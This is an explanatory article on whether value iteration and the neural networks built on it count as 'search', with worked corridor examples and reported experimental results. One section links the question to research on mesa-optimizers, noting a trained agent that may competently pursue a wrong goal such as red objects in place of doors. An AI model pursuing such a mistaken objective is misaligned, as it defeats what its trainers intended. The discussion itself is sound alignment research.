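# Does dynamic programming by repeated local Bellman updates count as search?

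## Planning, Bellman updates and what "search" means

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means using a model of the world to work out how to act in it. Value iteration is one of the standard methods. A program gives every situation a value, which represents how much reward an agent can collect from there. It then repeatedly recomputes each value from those of the neighbouring situations until the values stop changing. On a map with a goal in one corner, the final values fall with distance from the goal, and an agent that always steps to the neighbour with the highest value takes a shortest route. Some neural networks, including value iteration networks and gated path planning networks (explained in the next section), run this kind of computation each time they choose an action.

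The method is hard to classify because each update involves only one cell of the map and the cells next to it, yet the finished map encodes a good route to the goal from every cell. The program never writes down a route, compares two routes, or starts from the agent's current position. Whether to call this "search" is partly a question about a word, but the answer matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, because an influential definition of a neural network with its own objective depends on that word.

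### The Markov decision process and the Bellman update

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. A state is a situation the agent can be in, such as a cell on a map. An action is something the agent can do there, such as stepping left. Transition probabilities specify how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. A reward is a number the agent receives for taking an action in a state. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards the later they come, so a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … in total. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

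A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A plan is a sequence of actions from one starting state. "Right, right, right, right" is a plan, and "in every cell, go right" is a policy. If a gust of wind pushes the agent back one cell, the plan fails but the policy still works. Value iteration produces a policy. Much of the dispute is about whether a method that never works with plans can be searching for one.

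The optimal value of a state is the largest total of discounted reward that an agent can expect from there, if it acts as well as possible. Value iteration starts from arbitrary values, usually zero, and applies the Bellman update, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ(s′) ]

Here s is the state whose value the program is updating, and Vₙ(s) is its value after n rounds. R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. The sum Σ runs over all possible next states and gives their average value, weighted by probability. The discount γ scales that average down, and maxₐ picks the action that makes the whole bracket largest. A state is therefore worth the best available combination of immediate reward and discounted next-state value. Where each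 action has only one possible outcome, as on most maps, the sum has a single term, the value of the next cell.

A sweep applies one Bellman update to every state. Value iteration repeats sweeps until the values stop changing, or in practice until the largest change in a sweep falls below a small threshold. It belongs to dynamic programming, the family of methods that store the answers to smaller problems and use them to solve larger ones. For any discount below 1, the values provably approach the optimal ones. The optimal policy then takes, in each state, the action that gives the maximum in the Bellman update.

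Value iteration is undisputedly a form of planning. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning, defines planning as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy, and value iteration takes R and P and returns a policy. The chapter also divides planning into state-space planning, which it describes as "a search through the state space" for an optimal policy or a path to a goal, and plan-space planning, in which a program starts with whole plans and transforms them into other plans. Value iteration is state-space planning, but this doesn't settle whether it is search, because the chapter uses "search" to sort research traditions and gives no test for what counts.

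### A corridor of four cells

For example, suppose an agent can step left or right in a corridor of four cells, A, B, C and D, with the goal just beyond D. A step left from A hits a wall and leaves the agent in A. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and every other step gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9, all values start at 0, and each sweep uses only the previous sweep's values.

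| After sweep | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first sweep changes only D's value, since D is the only cell where a single step earns a reward. In the second sweep, a step right from C earns no reward but leads to D, which is now worth 1, so C's value becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The third sweep gives B the value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the fourth gives A the value 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and a fifth changes nothing.

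For the first three sweeps, both of A's actions score 0, so an agent in A has no reason to prefer either direction. On the fourth sweep, right scores 0.729 and left still scores 0. Information about the goal travels one cell per sweep, and until it reaches A, A's value contains no information about where the goal is. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* shows the same effect in a maze of 47 cells with a reward of 1 at the exit. Its diagrams omit the arrow from any cell where all the actions have equal value. Halfway through its second trip, an agent that learned only from its own steps had an arrow in just one cell, the last before the exit. At the same point, an agent that also made 50 extra updates from a remembered model after each step had arrows across much of the maze.

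Once the values have settled, choosing actions takes very little computation. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) bases its network design on two observations. The values of all the states together encode everything about the optimal plan, but an agent needs only the values of the states it can reach in one step to choose its next action. In the corridor, an agent in A compares 0.81 for a step right with 0.729 for a step left, so it goes right and repeats the comparison in B. Four such comparisons produce the plan "right, right, right, right", though no part of the computation contained the whole sequence.

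### The same corridor by tree search

Tree search instead works forward from A. The program first generates the successors of A, which are A again after a step left and B after a step right. It then generates the successors of each of those, and so on. Four levels down, the tree has sixteen branches, one for each sequence of four actions, and thirty nodes below the root. Only one branch reaches the goal. Its reward of 1 comes on the fourth step, so it is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, while the other fifteen are worth 0. The program compares the branches and takes the first step of the branch with the highest value.

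The number matches the one in the table because, when the values start at zero, a cell's value after n sweeps equals the largest discounted reward that an agent can collect from that cell in n steps. A tree of depth n gives the same number by listing the possibilities one by one, but the sweeps don't need to list them because B's value already includes the best reward available from B in the remaining steps.

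The tree contains candidate plans that all begin at A, while the table contains one number per cell, so an agent can use it from any starting cell. The tree also needs more computation as the corridor gets longer. With four cells and two actions per cell, four sweeps take 32 evaluations, about the same as the tree's thirty nodes. With eight cells, eight sweeps take 128 evaluations, while the tree has 510 nodes, most of them repeats of cells it already contains. A program that remembers which cells it has visited avoids most of this repetition. In large problems, looking ahead from one position can be more practical than sweeping over all of them. Backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, so not even one sweep is feasible, but a program can still look a few moves ahead from the position on the board.

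### Why the word "search" came to matter

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when a trained neural network is itself an optimizer and not just the product of one. They count a system as an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of "possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies, or similar" and "looking for those elements that score high according to some objective function". The objective function must be "explicitly represented within the system". They call a trained model that meets this definition a mesa-optimizer.

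They worried that such a model's objective might not match the one it was trained on. In their toy example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may navigate just as skilfully to the red objects. An agent that plans well towards the wrong goal is more worrying than one that can't navigate a new maze.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, specifically the algorithm it runs, so behaviour alone can't show whether a system is one. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for anything, because its designer already did the searching. Similarly, finding short routes doesn't show that a network is a mesa-optimizer. That depends on how the network finds them and, if it does so by passing values between cells, on what counts as searching. Hubinger and colleagues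 count planning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms "search through possible plans, picking those that do well". Value iteration is a standard planning algorithm, but the table above contains no possible plans. A later section tests the definition against value iteration clause by clause.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) concedes that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. A footnote explains that the underlying concern is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. The paper assumes that search gives a system enough structure for one to expect such an objective, but adds that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. If search is not necessary, a network that plans by passing values around could be dangerous in the way the paper describes, whether or not its planning counts as search. In a 2021 interview on AXRP,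 a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger said that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define" and presented the search-based definition as a deliberately mechanistic choice among several.

CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, still teaches the 2019 framing in its online textbook, which refers to a "search (optimization) algorithm" as though the two terms were interchangeable. Others found that the definition left open what counts as search. *Searching for Search*, a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, grants that "search" has clear instances, such as A* (a route-finding algorithm) and Monte Carlo tree search (which grows its tree selectively, by trial play). But people disagree about natural selection and about gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. The clear instances tend to generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and use the results to narrow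 the field. Value iteration fits that pattern awkwardly, since it refines a set of numbers, none of which is a candidate route. However, the post also warns that a search may run over objects other than solutions, as when a chess player looks for threats before looking for moves. The absence of candidate routes is therefore some evidence that value iteration is not search, but not proof.

### Stored rules, cost estimates and direct solutions

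Alignment researchers often contrast search with "heuristics", a word that is also ambiguous. A heuristic can be a stored rule, learned earlier, that replaces search by linking a situation to an action without comparing futures, such as "in this corridor, go right". It can also be an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal, such as "A is about four steps away", which guides search. A* uses these estimates to decide which path to extend next.

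Hubinger and colleagues use both senses of "heuristic" within two paragraphs. They suggest that training will often produce "a network of highly-tuned heuristics rather than a mesa-optimizer", where heuristics are stored rules. They then describe the best chess and Go programs of the day as tree search "with learned heuristics", where heuristics are learned guidance for the search. *Searching for Search* similarly raises the concern that language models may be "a giant bag of heuristics" and elsewhere mentions the heuristic distance in A*. A reader who confuses the two senses could conclude that any system with learned heuristics is not searching, even though heuristics in the second sense are part of a search.

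This confusion is more likely with value iteration than with most methods, because its finished values give the exact distance to the goal (0.729 is 0.9³, which marks a cell four steps away) and its policy looks like a table of stored rules. But the program computed that table for this particular map, after receiving the goal's location. If the goal moves to the left of A, four sweeps of the same update give A the value 1 and D the value 0.729, and every action reverses. A network that had only learned "go right" would walk into the wall. The ability to plan for a new goal when only the goal input changes is usually called retargetability. Tamar and colleagues grant that a network without any planning computation could in principle learn the right response to every map, given training data that covered every map, but they consider this impractical.

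Whether value iteration counts as search depends on what we contrast search with. If the contrast is with following stored rules, it is hard to deny that value iteration is search, because it computes its answer afresh for each map. We can also contrast search with direct solution. Someone who wants the number that gives 12 when multiplied by 3 can try 1, 2, 3 and 4, or can divide 12 by 3. Dividing is not recalling a stored answer, but few people would call it search. The optimal values of a map with n cells are likewise the solution to n equations in n unknowns, one Bellman equation per cell, and value iteration solves them by repeated substitution. A person can therefore consistently hold that a network does far more than follow stored rules and that it still does not search.

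People have taken four views on whether repeated Bellman updates count as search. The first is that value iteration is uninformed search, meaning search without any estimate of which states are closer to the goal. The second is that any process that takes in a goal and returns a plan to achieve it is search, however it computes the plan. The third is that solving for values is not search, because the program never generates and compares alternative futures. The fourth is that value iteration and tree search lie on a continuum.

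## How value iteration networks and gated path planning networks compute plans

A value iteration network, or VIN, is a neural network whose middle layers can carry out the sweeps of the corridor table. Training sets the numbers in the update, including the rewards. Tamar and colleagues built the first VINs in 2016. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (Lee, Parisotto and colleagues, 2018) introduced the gated path planning network, or GPPN, which keeps the repeated local updates but replaces the Bellman update with a general-purpose learned one. This matters for the question of search because the replacement removes the step that picks the best of several actions in every cell.

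### Convolution and the Bellman update

For each cell of a grid, a convolution computes a weighted sum of the numbers in that cell and its neighbours. The weights form a small array called a kernel, and the same kernel applies at every cell. A 3×3 kernel has nine weights, one for the cell and eight for its neighbours. Image-recognition networks rely heavily on convolutions because a kernel that responds to an edge in one corner of a photograph also responds to the same edge elsewhere. A layer usually has several kernels, each of which produces its own output grid, called a channel.

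In the corridor, each kernel needs only three weights, for the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour. After the third sweep, the values of A, B, C and D were 0, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The kernel (0, 0, 0.9) replaces each value with 0.9 times the value to its right, which gives 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 0. The last number is 0 because the goal has value 0. Adding the reward of 1 for stepping from D into the goal gives the scores for stepping right, which are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The kernel (0.9, 0, 0) gives the scores for stepping left, which are 0, 0, 0.729 and 0.81. Taking the larger score in each cell produces 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the fourth row of the table. So one sweep of value iteration is one convolution per action, plus the rewards, followed by a maximum.

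### From image to move

In Tamar and colleagues' main experiment, the network received a two-layer image of a grid. One layer had a 1 at every obstacle and the other had a 1 at the goal, with 0 everywhere else. The agent could move in eight directions.

Two ordinary convolutional layers first turn the image into a reward map R, a grid with one number per cell. The network learns to produce these rewards during training, without target values for them.

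The planning block then starts from a value map V and applies one pair of kernels per action channel a. The kernel uₐ weights the rewards around a cell and the kernel wₐ weights the values around it:

Qₐ(i, j) = Σ [ uₐ(k, l) R(i+k, j+l) + wₐ(k, l) V(i+k, j+l) ]

V(i, j) ← maxₐ Qₐ(i, j)

Here i and j are the cell's position, and the sum runs over the nine offsets (k, l) in its 3×3 neighbourhood. Qₐ(i, j) is the score of action a in that cell. The maximum over the channels becomes the cell's new value, and the network feeds the new value map and the unchanged reward map back into the same convolution. It does this K times. Tamar and colleagues set K to 10 for 8×8 grids, 20 for 16×16 and 36 for 28×28, so that information about the goal could reach every cell.

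Finally, the network reads the scores Qₐ at the agent's cell, and a last layer turns them into a probability for each of the eight moves. The network doesn't use the agent's position before this step, so one run of the planning block serves every possible starting cell, as the corridor table did.

| Bellman update | Value iteration network |
|---|---|
| State s | Cell (i, j) |
| Immediate reward for action a | Reward map, weighted by uₐ |
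| Discount times transition probabilities | The weights wₐ |
| Sum over next states | Sum over the 3×3 neighbourhood |
| Maximum over actions | Maximum over channels |
| Next sweep | Feeding V back into the same layer |
| Choosing the best action | Final layer, reading the scores at the agent's cell |

The right-hand column describes what the network can do, but the trained network may do something else. The weights wₐ don't have to be probabilities, or even positive. Each channel doesn't have to stand for a real move either, and Tamar and colleagues used ten channels for eight directions. They describe the block as an architecture capable of approximate value iteration, which is a weaker claim than saying it performs value iteration.

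Training adjusts all of these weights together. Tamar and colleagues generated 5,000 random grids, computed seven shortest paths on each with an ordinary planning algorithm, and trained the network to predict the next move at every step of those paths. The training program can calculate how a small change in any weight would change the predicted move, because every operation in the planning block, including the maximum, allows that calculation. It can therefore use an error in the predicted move to correct the kernels that produced the reward map, even though K rounds of updates lie in between.

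### Why walls have to go into the reward map

The weights wₐ are the same at every cell, but transitions in a real maze vary between cells. In the corridor, a step left moves the agent from B to A but has no effect at A. To represent both correctly, the "step left" kernel would have to be (0.9, 0, 0) at B and (0, 0.9, 0) at A, but a convolution uses the same kernel at both cells. Tamar and colleagues allowed transitions to depend on the map in their general framework, but in the grid experiments they used one fixed set of weights for all cells and maps.

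The planning block therefore treats walls as passable. The network can discourage plans that cross them only by giving wall cells a large negative reward, and trained VINs do this. Tamar and colleagues plotted the reward map for one of their test grids. It was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. The resulting value map peaked at the goal and sloped up towards it around the obstacles. Lee and colleagues trained their own VIN on mazes and found the same pattern of rewards. These results bear on whether a network has an objective of its own, because the only training signal was the correct move, yet the network learned a legible map of what to approach and what to avoid.

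Penalties are an imperfect substitute for walls because, as Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues (2018) point out in *Value Propagation Networks*, a penalty large enough for small maps can be too small for large ones. Suppose the penalty is 1 for entering a wall cell and 0.01 for any other step. If we ignore discounting, a route through one wall cell then scores better than any detour that is more than 99 steps longer. A small map may contain no such detours, so training on small maps doesn't push the penalty higher, and the network fails only on larger ones.

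The penalties can be too weak even on small maps. In *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, Ishida and Henriques (2021) trained a VIN on 4,000 mazes and found that in 24.6% of cells, at least one move into a wall scored as high as or higher than a legal move. The agent also often got stuck at false peaks in the value map, where every neighbouring cell had a lower value than the current one. Exact value iteration on the true maze produces no such peaks.

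The goal causes a similar problem. Its value should stay at 0, because the task ends there, but a shared kernel treats it like any other cell. With the corridor kernels, the goal gets a value of 0.9 from D in the second sweep. D's value then rises to 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81 in the third, as though the agent could step off the goal and collect the reward again, and eventually approaches 5.26. The agent still goes the right way, because the inflated values rise towards the goal, but they no longer measure the reward available.

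### The 2016 experiments

Tamar and colleagues tested the VIN on grids that were not in its training data, with random obstacles, goals and starting positions. A run succeeded if the agent reached the goal without hitting an obstacle. They compared the VIN with two networks that have no planning block. One was a network with five convolutional layers. The other was a "fully convolutional" network whose first-layer kernels were large enough to span the entire map.

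| Grid | VIN | Plain convolutional | Fully convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

Information about the goal reaches every cell in the fully convolutional network's first layer, so poor reach can't explain its failures. On 28×28 grids, it also chose a different move from the demonstration only 9% of the time, against 11% for the VIN. Tamar and colleagues suggest that the networks without a planning block learned the easily predictable parts of each route and failed elsewhere, while the VIN made its errors on parts that mattered less.

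"Value Iteration Networks" also tests whether the VIN did better merely because it was deeper. A network with K separate layers can represent everything that a VIN can, so the test gave each of the K rounds its own weights and retrained the network on 16×16 grids. Success fell from 99.3% to 95.6% with the full training set, and from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of it. Sharing weights across rounds therefore helped, particularly when there were fewer training examples. This would be expected if the right computation for the task repeats a single rule, though a network with fewer weights to learn often needs less data anyway.

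In another test, the networks learned without demonstrations, through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other step. On 8×8 maps, the VIN reached the goal in 90.9% of test runs and the plain convolutional network in 86.9%. On 16×16 maps, the VIN reached it in 82.5% and the plain network in 33.1%, although the plain network had twice as many training iterations.

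Tamar and colleagues also trained a VIN to find routes across the surface of Mars from overhead photographs, without telling it which slopes were too steep. It succeeded in 84.8% of cases, compared with 90.3% for a conventional planner that used obstacle predictions from a network trained on labelled slopes. In another experiment, the agent followed links through a children's edition of Wikipedia towards a page that matched a short text. The planning block worked on a small graph of the top categories instead of a grid. From the root page, the VIN barely beat a network without planning, with 1,030 successes against 1,025 in 2,000 queries. The gain was larger from random pages, where the agent may first have to go back up the tree of categories. The VIN had 346 successes against 304 in 4,000 queries, though both networks failed more than 90% of the time.

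Whether planning blocks beat ordinary networks depends on which ordinary network they are compared with. In *Capability Iteration Network for Robot Path Planning*, Nie, Gao and colleagues (2021) compared a VIN with ResNet18, a deeper image-recognition network, after training on 10,000 mazes. They measured the share of cells from which the network's route had the shortest possible length. ResNet18 did better on 8×8 mazes (99.7% against 98.9%), 15×15 mazes (97.4% against 89.1%) and 28×28 mazes (86.5% against 80.9%). The VIN did better only on 45×45 mazes (63.3% against 54.0%). Good routes on a small map are therefore weak evidence that a network plans by value iteration, or that it plans at all.

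### The gated path planning network

Lee and colleagues first observed that a VIN is already a recurrent network, meaning that it repeatedly applies the same update to a state it carries along. In a VIN the state is the value map. Each round combines the previous state with the input, which is the reward map, and applies a fixed function to the result, namely the maximum over channels. Recurrent networks normally use other functions, and researchers had known for years that simple recurrent updates are hard to train because the signals that correct the weights tend to vanish or explode over many rounds. Lee and colleagues asked whether the VIN's particular form of update was necessary.

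They replaced it with a long short-term memory (LSTM) update, a standard remedy for the training problem. An LSTM carries two vectors, a memory c and an output h. In each round it computes a candidate vector g from the incoming signal and the previous output, along with three vectors of "gates", f, i and o, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. It then updates, entry by entry:

c ← f · c + i · g

h ← o · tanh(c)

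The gate f sets how much of the old memory to keep, i sets how much of the candidate to add, and o sets how much of the memory to pass on. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, the memory stays almost unchanged in that round, which keeps the training signal from fading over many rounds.

A GPPN runs one such LSTM in every cell, with the same weights everywhere. In each round, a convolution gathers the outputs h of the cell and its neighbours, and the LSTM uses the result to update the cell's memory. Lee and colleagues' GPPN kept vectors of 150 entries for each cell, while a VIN keeps one number.

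In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the convolution condenses all the neighbouring vectors into one number, which the cell's LSTM then receives. This happens in each round, as in value iteration, though the number need not be a value. The researchers also stopped supplying the reward map in every round, since it had made little difference in early trials. Later rounds therefore have only the information about the walls and the goal that is stored in the cells' vectors.

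Lee and colleagues compared the two designs on 15×15 mazes, again measuring the percentage of cells from which the network's route was as short as possible. With 25,000 training mazes and moves in four directions, the best GPPN scored 99.2% and the best VIN 93.9%. With moves in eight directions, the scores were 98.8% and 96.3%. When the agent had to turn before moving in a new direction, they were 99.3% and 98.4%.

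They had expected the VIN to catch up when training data was scarce, because its structure already resembles a planning algorithm. Instead the gap widened, as these scores for four-direction mazes show:

| Training mazes | VIN | GPPN |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | 97.8% |
| 25,000 | 93.9% | 99.2% |
| 100,000 | 97.3% | 99.9% |

A GPPN trained on 10,000 mazes did slightly better than a VIN trained on 100,000. Lee and colleagues concluded that a good learned planner does not need the VIN's built-in structure, but they allowed that the structure might help and that the difficulty of training a VIN might hide the benefit. The VIN's accuracy often fluctuated during training and depended more on the random starting weights than the GPPN's did. In four-direction mazes, the VIN needed 17 passes through the training data to reach 90%, while the GPPN needed three.

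### What the gated network gives up

A VIN explicitly compares the scores of the actions in each cell and keeps the highest. A GPPN instead uses an LSTM, which only adds, multiplies and applies squashing functions. The LSTM may learn to approximate a maximum, but its design doesn't force it to. The argument that a VIN searches because it compares actions in every cell therefore doesn't extend to a GPPN without evidence about what its trained weights do.

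A plot of a VIN's value map shows a slope towards the goal, while a GPPN has 150 numbers per cell with no assigned meaning, so no single one has to represent value. The difference is one of degree, since Ishida and Henriques argue that the numbers in a VIN already lose some of their meaning as rewards and values because its update departs from the Bellman update. *Highway Value Iteration Networks* (2024) describes the GPPN as a black box with less built-in bias towards planning, and suggests that it may be better suited to learning patterns for short routes than to planning long ones. This is a conjecture based on the GPPN's poor scores on long routes, not on an examination of the network's internals.

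Finally, there is no guarantee that a GPPN's updates converge. Exact value iteration has one, and the reason is simple. Take any two value maps and apply a sweep to both. Averaging over next states can't increase the largest difference between them, and neither can taking a maximum, while the discount shrinks it. If one of the two maps holds the optimal values, which a sweep leaves unchanged, then each sweep brings the other map closer:

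largest error after n sweeps ≤ γⁿ × largest error at the start

With a discount of 0.9, at most 12% of the initial error remains after 20 sweeps and about 0.5% after 50.

The argument requires the transition weights to be probabilities and the discount to be below 1. An LSTM update satisfies neither condition, so a GPPN that runs for more rounds might settle, drift or cycle. A VIN's learned weights need not satisfy them either. If the weights in a kernel sum to 1.1, values can grow by 10% each round. The theorem that value iteration converges to the optimum therefore doesn't automatically apply to a network modelled on it.

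Lee and colleagues built a "Hyper-VIN", in which another network uses the map to predict separate transition weights for every cell, so the Hyper-VIN can represent exact value iteration. They reasoned that if it matched the real algorithm, this would be some evidence that such networks compute values and not some less interpretable quantity. It didn't match the algorithm, so a network that can represent value iteration won't necessarily learn it. In four-direction mazes, Hyper-VINs averaged 75.1% over seven training runs, compared with 85.8% for ordinary VINs and 98.9% for GPPNs.

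The other comparison was with value iteration itself, run as an ordinary program with the true maze and 20 sweeps. It found the shortest route in 94.2% of cases, fewer than the GPPN, and found no route in the rest. Twenty sweeps carry information only 20 cells, and some routes in a 15×15 maze are longer. The GPPN in this comparison used 11×11 kernels, which let information travel up to five cells per round. With enough sweeps, value iteration would have solved every maze, so the result doesn't show that the GPPN plans better than an optimal algorithm.

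### Later networks

The 2016 and 2018 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Much of the later work returned to the VIN and fixed its transitions so that walls could block movement.

Nardelli and colleagues let a network compute a propagation number p between 0 and 1 for each cell, along with a reward r. A value of p near 1 lets value pass through the cell, and a value near 0 blocks it. In their simplest design, MVProp, each cell's value starts at r and then follows this rule:

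v ← max( v, max over neighbours of [ r + p (v′ − r) ] )

Here v′ is the neighbour's value. Suppose that in the corridor the goal has r = 1 and the other cells have r = 0 and p = 0.9. The values settle at 0.9 in D, 0.81 in C, 0.729 in B and 0.656 in A, which are the familiar table's values multiplied once more by the discount. The goal stays at 1 because the bracket mixes its own reward with a smaller neighbouring value, so it can't exceed 1. The update also restores part of the convergence guarantee that a VIN lacks. Values can only rise, and none can exceed the largest reward on the map, so the updates converge whatever numbers the network has learned, although those numbers still determine whether the final values are right.

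After reinforcement learning, MVProp reached the goal in every test run on 16×16, 32×32 and 64×64 maps. The VIN that Nardelli and colleagues trained for comparison reached it in 63.6%, 15.6% and 4.0% of runs. They used no demonstrations, and VINs are known to be hard to train without them, so the gap reflects differences in training as much as in planning.

Nie and colleagues fixed the reward map by hand, at 10 for the goal and −0.5 everywhere else. Their capability iteration network learns only which moves are possible, from a 3×3 patch of the map around each cell, and its value updates have no learned parameters. On 45×45 mazes it found shortest routes from 99.0% of cells, compared with 92.3% for a GPPN and 63.3% for a VIN. Ishida and Henriques's network, CALVIN, learns the probability that each move is available in each cell and has an explicit action for ending the task at the goal. With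 4,000 training mazes it reached the goal in 99.0% of runs, compared with 91.3% for the GPPN and 75.6% for the VIN. The share of cells in which some move into a wall scored at least as high as a legal one fell from 24.6% to 1.6%.

These results bear on the question that Lee and colleagues left open. Both networks have more built-in planning structure than a GPPN, and both beat it with modest amounts of training data. So the right structure does seem to help a learned planner. The VIN's trouble probably came from departing from value iteration at the walls, which training had to make up for, rather than from staying too close to value iteration.

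In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) also computed each cell's transition weights from the map. On 35×35 mazes with routes of up to 100 steps, their network succeeded in every test, while the GPPN succeeded in 95.7% and the VIN in 68.4%. (A later section discusses their runs of thousands of rounds.) To keep training stable, they forced the weights for each action to be positive and sum to 1. Without this step, the numbers overflowed and the network failed on every task. The weights are then probabilities, but the update has no discount, so the usual convergence proof still doesn't apply.

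*Neural Value Iteration* (2025) combines value iteration with neural networks in a different way. It deals with problems in which the agent can't observe its state and has to act on a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. Whereas in a VIN the planning happens inside the network, here an ordinary program does the planning and, as it goes, trains a set of neural networks to store the values of beliefs.

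*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, uses value iteration to choose an agent's next subgoal, running it on a small problem that the agent has estimated itself. It also describes value iteration, in passing, as a search in the space of "deterministic greedy policies". A greedy policy takes the highest-scoring action in every state, so each value map implies one. In the corridor, each sweep makes one more cell of the implied policy point right, until all four do. On this description, value iteration moves through a space of whole policies. But it never compares one policy with another, and it reaches the next one only by updating values cell by cell.

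## The view that value iteration is an uninformed form of search

Value iteration can be treated as a search through states, rather than policies, with no guidance about where to look. In their 2010 survey, *Heuristic Search for Planning under Uncertainty*, Bonet and Hansen write that the traditional dynamic programming approach to Markov decision processes "can be viewed as a form of 'blind' or uninformed search". On this view, value iteration is to guided planning methods what breadth-first search is to A*. Bonet and Hansen don't argue for this description at length, but most of the support for it comes from how the algorithms work.

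### From every action sequence to value iteration

Suppose the corridor has 20 cells, with the agent in the leftmost cell and the goal just beyond the rightmost one. The rewards, the discount and the left wall are the same as in the four-cell corridor. The shortest route takes 20 steps.

The simplest planner tries every sequence of 20 actions. With two actions per step, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences. The planner simulates each one, which takes about 21 million steps in total, and keeps the one with the highest total discounted reward. Few people would deny that this is search, since it generates candidates and compares their scores. Sequences that start with the same actions can share the simulation of those actions, which turns the list into a tree and cuts the work to about 2.1 million steps.

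Most of the tree is repetition, as in the four-cell corridor. Its bottom level has over a million nodes, but the agent can only be in one of the 20 cells or at the goal. For example, "left, left" and "right, left" both leave the agent in the leftmost cell with 18 steps to go. What the agent can earn from there doesn't depend on how it got there, so the program needs to work out the best continuation only once. After d steps the agent can be in d + 1 cells, so the program can replace the 2ᵈ nodes at that depth with d + 1. Over all 20 steps, this leaves 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 combinations of a cell and a number of remaining steps, or 420 action evaluations with two actions each.

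Merging branches can't lose the best plan because any part of an optimal plan is itself optimal. Otherwise, replacing that part with a better one would improve the whole plan. LaValle (2020) derives value iteration directly from this principle in *2.3.1 Optimal Fixed-Length Plans*.

The program can now work backward. A cell with no steps left is worth 0, and a Bellman update computes the value of a cell with n steps left from the values of cells with n − 1 steps left.

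The program had to work forward from the agent's cell to find which 210 combinations matter. The last change is to skip this forward pass and compute a value for every cell at every number of remaining steps, which takes 20 × 20 × 2 = 800 action evaluations. The program is then running 20 sweeps of value iteration, and it can discard older values because each sweep uses only those from the sweep before.

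| Method | Action evaluations | Starting cells covered |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence, simulated separately | 20,971,520 | 1 |
| Tree with shared openings | 2,097,150 | 1 |
| Tree with merged branches | 420 | 1 |
| 20 sweeps of value iteration | 800 | 20 |

Almost all of the saving comes from merging. Updating every cell nearly doubles the work, but it gives the best action for each of the 20 starting cells instead of just one.

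The 800 evaluations give the same answer as the million sequences because each comparison rejects many sequences at once. With ten steps left, there are 1,024 ways to continue from a cell, and 512 of them begin with a step left. If the update gives a higher score to a step right, it rules out all 512 together. (Whether the program has thereby evaluated those 512 is the main dispute in the view that solving for values is not search.)

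The equivalence also holds for starting values other than zero. After n sweeps, each cell has the value that a tree search of depth n would give it if the search used the starting values to score the positions at the ends of its branches.

A series of small changes can still turn one kind of thing into another, so the derivation doesn't prove that value iteration is search. But anyone who denies that it is should be able to identify the step where the procedure stopped being search. Merging is the obvious candidate, because the program then no longer holds a separate score for every sequence, though A* also merges and is still considered search. When A* finds two paths to the same state, it keeps the better one and drops the other.

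### Breadth-first search, Bellman–Ford and Dijkstra

Breadth-first search is a standard example of uninformed search. It visits every cell one step from its starting cell, then every cell two steps away, and so on. On the small map below, G is the goal, # is a wall and the agent can move up, down, left or right. Each number is the round in which a breadth-first search starting from G reaches that cell.

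| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | G |
| Row 2 | 4 | # | # | 1 |
| Row 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The same numbers show in which sweep of value iteration each cell first gets a value above 0. The first sweep changes only the two cells next to the goal, giving each a value of 1. Their neighbours get 0.9 in the second sweep. The bottom-left cell is last, getting 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 in the fifth sweep.

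This happens on any such map, because information about the goal travels one cell per sweep. The value of a cell n steps from the goal rises in sweep n. It never changes after that, because a longer route to the same reward is worth less.

The match with breadth-first search requires equal step costs, one outcome per action and a reward only at the goal. It takes a slightly different form if each step costs 1 and the program minimises total undiscounted cost. If all values start at zero, a cell's value after n sweeps is the smaller of n and its distance from the goal. Every sweep changes every cell that hasn't reached its final value, but the cells still reach their final values in breadth-first order.

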